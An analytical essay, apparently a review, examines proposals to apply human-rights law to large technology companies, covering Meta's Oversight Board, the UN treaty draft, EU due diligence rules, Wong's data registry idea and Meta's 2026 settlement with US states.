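Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examines three attempts to extend human-rights law to large technology companies. One is the UN's work on business and human rights, including the Guiding Principles and a proposed treaty. Shany finds that this work still operates mostly through states, and that companies can in practice choose how far to engage with it.

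Meta made the second attempt itself. In a 2021 policy, it committed to the Guiding Principles and promised to honour international human rights as far as possible when national law conflicts with them. The Oversight Board applies these standards to Meta's content decisions. Shany is impressed by the Board's body of rulings but notes that the arrangement is voluntary. No other major technology company had set up anything similar.

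The third attempt comes from the UN's special rapporteurs, independent experts who normally monitor states. David Kaye, then the rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended in 2015 that companies, like states, should not block encrypted communications. He later went to Silicon Valley to research content regulation. By 2023, rapporteurs in that post had sent at least 14 letters about individual complaints to companies including Google, TikTok, Telegram and the spyware maker NSO Group. The companies replied only sporadically and faced no penalty for not replying.

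Shany concludes that none of this work provides a clear theoretical basis for applying human-rights law directly to businesses. Wong's account of companies as governors could help to provide one. Shany suggests that lawyers should adapt the obligations sector by sector, taking account of any governing functions that companies perform. Meta's moderation of speech would be the easiest place to start, because it closely resembles a state's regulation of speech. He is less sure about AI-based decisions and cloud services, where a company's relationship with an individual has no close parallel in a state's.

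He also asks whether human-rights law is the right tool. The EU has regulated large platforms through its Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which shows that ordinary regulation is feasible when states have the political will to cooperate. This supports the reading of Wong that relies least on her theory of companies as governors.

### Would companies gain too much discretion?

Human-rights law lets states limit many rights. For example, a state may restrict speech if the restriction has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. If Meta owed the same duties as a state, it would presumably have the same discretion to weigh one right against another, although its users can't vote it out.

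Wong could reply that Meta already balances competing values. Under its community standards, it weighs expression against authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity, and it decides the balance however it likes. A legal duty would force it to give reasons that outsiders could test.

That is a good reply, but a legal duty would also change Meta's standing. In Wong's recent work, Meta governs through power rather than authority. A mandate from international law would give it some authority, and users might find its decisions harder to challenge. To avoid this, Wong would have to insist that someone outside the company make the final decisions.

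Wong could also fall back on the Guiding Principles and ask companies only to respect rights. Shany thinks the distinction between duties to refrain and duties to act is too crude, because the two depend on each other. For example, a platform that must not contribute to violence has to police what its users post, which restricts their speech.

### Would states be let off?

Even if Meta had to protect free expression, a government would in principle still have to protect it too. The government might blame Meta whenever its citizens lost that freedom, but two parties can owe a person the same protection, as a hospital and a surgeon both do. Under the commentary to the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility does not diminish the state's obligations.

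In practice, the roles of states and companies can still shift. In a case about a post on the imprisonment of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, the Oversight Board was particularly concerned about Facebook removing content on matters of public interest in countries with weak protections for rights. Shany sees this as a reversal, with the company expected to correct the failures of states. Users in those countries benefit somewhat, but only as long as Meta is willing.

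Killock (2026), in *Why we need to talk about power*, written for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, warns that answering concentrated corporate power only with concentrated state power risks merging the two. This danger is Wong's best reply to the case for relying on states alone. A company with human-rights duties of its own would have a reason to refuse when a government asks it to censor or spy, but a company bound only by national law would not.

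### The law in 2026

A UN working group has been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014. The July 2023 draft, which Shany analyses, would require states to make companies carry out human-rights due diligence, which means looking for harm and preventing it. States would also have to make companies liable for abuses and let victims sue in national courts. In some cases companies would have to prevent abuses by third parties they control, manage or supervise, which goes further than respecting rights. Every legal duty in the draft still falls on states, so the treaty would help someone like Aldaco only if the United States joined and changed its law.

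The European Union has already adopted binding rules, though it has since cut them back. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to find and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. They also delayed compliance until July 2029.

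The largest American technology companies earn enough in Europe to fall under the directive, but many of the smaller firms that Wong counts as Big Tech do not. National regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, but the amendments removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so each country's law will determine whether victims can sue.

The Supreme Court of Canada has come closest to recognising direct duties for companies. In *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers alleged that they were forced to work at a mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. They based some of their claims on customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice rather than by treaty. Nevsun asked the court to dismiss these claims, but the judges refused by five votes to four, holding that it was not "plain and obvious" that customary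 law could never bind a corporation.

The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether Nevsun was liable. The workers had also alleged slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity, which international law prohibits in the strongest terms. A lawyer for someone in Aldaco's position would have to persuade a court that misuse of personal data belongs in the same class, or that customary law also binds companies in cases of lesser wrongs.

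## How could the companies be held to account?

No human-rights treaty yet binds companies. The most developed example of a technology company answering to human-rights standards is the Oversight Board, which Meta created for itself and which began work in 2020. Wong treats the board as evidence that Meta governs and as an example that other companies might follow.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, proposed the Board to decide disputes over posts on Facebook and Instagram. The legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Molly Land describe its procedure in *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*. A case starts when a user contests Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, or when Meta refers one of its own decisions to the Board. The Board takes submissions from the user, Meta and outsiders, and gives written reasons. It can order Meta to restore the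 post, delete it or put it behind a warning screen.

That order binds Meta only for the post in question, though Meta has agreed to consider treating identical posts the same way. Anything the Board says about Meta's wider policies is a recommendation, which Meta must answer within 60 days and may reject. The Board has no say over how Meta ranks posts in the news feed, over political advertising, or over posts that Meta takes down to comply with local law.

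Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, Meta can't withdraw money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. The trust covers the Board's costs up to 2027. After that, the Board will probably survive only if Meta agrees to keep paying.

The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension but asked Meta to replace the open-ended penalty with a fixed one, and Meta chose two years. The Board also recommended a policy for crises, which Meta created in August 2022.

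Wong counted 34 decisions by Meta's Oversight Board as of February 2023, and Helfer and Land put the pace at twelve to sixteen a year. Users post billions of items a day, so the Board can matter only if its recommendations change how Meta treats posts the Board never reviews. By its own count, the Board had made more than 300 recommendations after five years, and Meta had implemented 75% of them.

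Some of these recommendations had large effects. The Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%. Meta also now tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request, unless the law forbids it. But the 75% figure counts easy and hard recommendations alike. Meta has not published the data the Board requested on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, which would show whether its mistakes are isolated or systemic.

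Wong wrote in 2024 that we might expect other companies to copy Meta in using public law to justify their decisions. None had set up independent oversight like Meta's by the time of the five-year report, and there is no sign that any has since. The Board's leaders were still asking them to, and in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urge every platform to accept some form of it. Meta created the Board during scandals over privacy and the violence in Myanmar, when it badly needed to look more trustworthy. A company without a scandal of that size would take on the cost and the public criticism for much less in return.

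### A tribunal, or rule by experts?

Helfer and Land defend the Board by comparing it with international human-rights tribunals such as the European Court of Human Rights. Like the Board, these tribunals hear far fewer cases than people bring, have only the powers their creators agreed to, and depend on those creators to comply. Helfer and Land think such bodies do more good by pressing for better procedures and developing the law than by correcting individual errors. They see the Board's practice of attaching non-binding advice to narrow rulings as a strength, because it lets the Board expand its authority gradually without provoking Meta. They acknowledge that Meta may resist anyway, or use the Board to fend off stricter regulation.

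Wong writes little about what human-rights duties would require of a company in a particular dispute, and the Board could fill that gap case by case. The comparison with the European Court is weakest on independence. Many states created the Court and no single one of them can close it, whereas Meta alone set up the Board and pays for it.

Brenda Dvoskin objects to the method itself in *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (2023). The paper begins with the Board's ruling on Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, a figure from Dutch folklore traditionally played in blackface. Facebook banned blackface caricatures in August 2020 and deleted a video of two adults dressed as the character. In April 2021 the Board said that human-rights law would not generally allow a state to ban blackface outright, but that Facebook had met its human-rights responsibilities by adopting such a ban. The Board distinguished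 "objective harm" from "subjective offense". As evidence of harm, it relied on experts' reports that blackface reinforces stereotypes and damages self-esteem.

Dvoskin objects that the Board presented a contestable choice as a deduction from law. If human rights already express the public interest, experts in human rights can govern speech and the public need not take part. The Board partly concedes the point about method in its five-year report, which says that applying states' obligations to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". Helfer and Land regard this as legal development, while Dvoskin regards it as policymaking disguised as law.

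Her objection is awkward for Wong, who wants data stakeholders to have a say in the rules. People who accept the same human-rights treaties can still disagree about Black Pete. Wong's best reply is to use human rights to secure people a part in making the rules, without expecting rights to determine what the rules are. Dvoskin also discusses a participatory version of the project. The Board invites public comments on its cases, which is a small step towards such participation.

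The Black Pete ruling also gave Meta more freedom than a state would have, so it is a poor precedent for anyone who wants companies to carry a state's full duties. The Board doesn't address most of what Wong means by "making realities", because it can't review ranking and hears disputes about posts rather than data collection.

### A registry for sensitive data

Wong's own proposals start with data collection. In a 2024 article for The Conversation, Wong argues that governments can't keep pace with algorithms or computing power but have long experience in managing data. For example, statistical agencies decide what to count, and Canada and the United States let researchers see individual census responses only through restricted centres. Wong also thinks laws on how companies use AI, such as the EU's AI Act, leave a gap, because a government can ban a system that recognises faces in public,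 but companies may already have collected the facial data.

The article proposes a national or global registry for companies that want to collect potentially sensitive data about people. For example, a doorbell maker that wanted its cameras to recognise visitors would have to file an application saying what data it wants to collect and why. If it planned to make the data widely accessible, it would also have to justify that and put safeguards in place. The registry could refuse, or it could let the company store the faces of household members for two years, solely to tell the owner who is at the door. If a regulator later discovered that the company had been training an advertising system on the faces of passers-by, it could confirm that the permission on file doesn't cover this and punish the company.

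Wong wants registration to be onerous, so that companies will decide some data aren't worth the paperwork.

The article leaves most of the design open. Wong doesn't say whether an existing privacy regulator or a new body would run the registry, or what makes data "potentially sensitive". Wong suggests dignity and autonomy as grounds for deciding that some data should not exist, but an official would need a more exact test to decide whether a homeowner's convenience justifies recording a courier's face. The article also leaves unclear whether the courier could object, whether the company could appeal, and what the punishment would be. A fine might matter less to the doorbell maker than an order to delete the system it had trained.

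Foreign companies are another difficulty. A national registry could refuse them permission, but it could enforce the refusal only against companies with sales or assets in the country that they didn't want to lose. A global registry would need governments to agree on what counts as sensitive. Some of those governments would also welcome a list of which companies hold data on their critics.

The proposal also fits badly with Wong's point that sticky data are mundane and linked. A record of when someone leaves the house isn't obviously sensitive, and a company might never have to register it, yet a year of such records can reveal a job, an illness or an affair. The registry would have to examine combinations of data as well as each collection. It would also need a rule for data that companies already hold. Otherwise it would protect Google and Meta from newer competitors, who would need permission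 to collect data that the older companies had gathered freely.

### Collecting less

Later in the article, Wong says that stronger and more global enforcement of existing data-minimisation policies "seems like a better idea". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, has required organisations since 2018 to limit personal data to what their stated purpose needs. Under a rule like this, the doorbell maker would decide for itself what data it needed, without applying to anyone first, and a regulator could challenge the decision afterwards.

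That is much cheaper to run than a registry, but the company itself describes the purpose, and a purpose as vague as improving its service can justify collecting almost any data. Wong suggests that where the rules are ambiguous, regulators could cite human rights as a legitimate reason to disallow the collection.

Wong also wants governments to encourage AI that learns from less data. The article mentions researchers who get good results from smaller models, and others who study how babies generalise from a few experiences. It doesn't say whether governments would use grants, tax breaks or their own purchasing. Such research might weaken the excuse that AI needs all the data it can get, but companies that sell targeted advertising would still want to know what their users do.

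### Data literacy and libraries

Wong also proposes a right to data literacy, as part of the existing right to education. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, Wong says people need to learn how data are made, how to use them and the consequences of creating them. Community programmes already teach this to people who aren't data scientists. Estonia has led the way in teaching it in schools, but other countries will take years to change their curricula, so Wong wants them to fund libraries to teach data literacy in the meantime, much as libraries have helped people learn to read. Wong presented the idea to the Canadian Urban Libraries Council in April 2025 and the British Columbia Library Association that November.

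Wong wants training to change for engineers as well, so that they consider how their inventions will affect society.

The Canadian government has since promised free AI training to everyone in the country, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The same document sets a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, which suggests that the training is largely meant to help people use AI. Wong's version would also teach them to ask who collected the data and why.

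Literacy alone would not hold companies to account. The duty to educate falls on states, so this new right would add to their obligations but not to Meta's. Claire Madeup could understand video doorbells perfectly and still have to walk past fifty of them to buy groceries. Literacy would matter if it helped people like her recognise a shared grievance and put pressure on lawmakers, as Wong hopes.

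### The newspaper articles

Wong has made this case in Canadian newspapers since 2025. The Globe and Mail published "Digital Sovereignty is a Means to an Uncertain Goal", written with Jamie Duncan, on 17 July 2025. The Montreal Gazette published "Canada's AI strategy must not leave citizens behind", written with Valérie Kindarji, on 21 October. The Globe and Mail article on holding Big Tech accountable followed in January 2026.

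After the national AI strategy came out, Wong criticized it in *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news* (The Source, 2026). Wong objects most to the strategy calling data about Canadians a "strategic national asset", because that description gives very little idea of how the government will look after them. Wong estimates that about $2.1 billion of the $2.3 billion goes to companies, infrastructure and partnerships. The pillars on protecting and empowering citizens include $50 million for AI safety research, $80 million for job skills and job searches, and $50 million to help artists and writers use AI.

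The article says the government should govern AI properly before promoting it, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the government could run the registry impartially. A government that regards its citizens' data as a national asset has an interest in companies collecting more of it, so if it ran the registry, it would be judging applications that it wanted to approve. Wong's proposal would therefore need a regulator with real independence from the ministry that promotes AI.

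### Which companies answer?

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre asks companies to respond publicly to allegations of abuse. Its *Accusations and actions* covers more than 700 requests to over 300 technology companies from 2013 to 2023. Companies answered 48% of them, a notably lower rate than in clothing, mining or farming. The response rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023. Meta received the most requests, 43. Apple and Telegram answered none of theirs.

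Companies that had made some public commitment answered more often.

| Companies | Share of requests answered |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the UN Global Compact | 65% |
| With a human-rights policy | 62% |
| Members of the Global Network Initiative | 60% |
| With transparency reports | 54% |
| All technology companies | 48% |
| With a code of conduct | 44% |
| With none of these policies or reports | 36% |

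Adopting a policy may not cause companies to answer letters, since companies that care about their reputation are more likely to do both. An answer also isn't a remedy, because a company can reply with a flat denial.

The results were more discouraging in 2025, when the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre and the World Benchmarking Alliance asked 11 large technology companies about more than 200 allegations of gender-based harm. Only Foxconn and Samsung responded before publication, according to the Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*. Meta had the most allegations, 57 according to the Centre's *Biggest names in tech fail to address systemic harms*, although it had a human-rights policy and an Oversight Board. The Centre wants laws that require companies to identify and address human-rights risks, and its figures give little reason to rely on goodwill.

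### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta gave up far more when it faced a trial. In 2023 a group of American states sued it, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misled the public about the dangers, and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial opened on 18 August 2026. The parties announced a settlement on 26 August, and the judge signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

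Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). A separate Texas agreement could bring the total to about $18 billion, based on figures in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing (Scientific American, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

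The states used the courts to make Meta hand over internal research, which showed that the company understood the risks to minors, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The Oversight Board has never had comparable power to get information. Meta appears to decide for itself what the Board reasonably needs, and it has turned down some of the Board's requests.

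They did this without human-rights law, relying instead on a federal children's privacy law and on state laws, such as California's, against false advertising and unfair competition. They therefore didn't have to prove that Meta governs anyone. This supports reading Wong as arguing that states should simply regulate companies more strictly. The privacy claim is also the part of the case closest to Wong's proposals, because the children's privacy law restricts data collection itself.

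The settlement places few limits, though, on collecting data from anyone older than 12. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that Meta may still use behavioural data to work out how to keep people on its apps, and that teenagers get the non-personalised feed only if they or their parents choose it. EPIC would limit the data behind any user's feed to preferences the user has expressly stated, unless an adult opts in to more. A regulator could check compliance with this form of data minimisation, which is more precise than anything in Wong's article. The settlement does require minimisation for the age checks that Meta will now carry out, which themselves involve processing more data about users.

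In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued more broadly that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and called for rules that address the business model. Wong's registry is an attempt at such a rule, since a company would need permission before collecting anything sensitive.

The settlement also tries to get other companies to follow, a problem the Oversight Board never solved. Up to $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making their own payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour. Meta (2026) publicly called on both companies to join. It would owe more if they did, but it would no longer risk losing teenagers to apps with looser limits.

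But the agreement covers only the United States, and according to the Board, 95% of Meta's users live elsewhere. A teenager in Nairobi can appeal to the Oversight Board over a deleted post, but will get the two-hour limit only if Meta chooses to extend it or Kenya requires Meta to.
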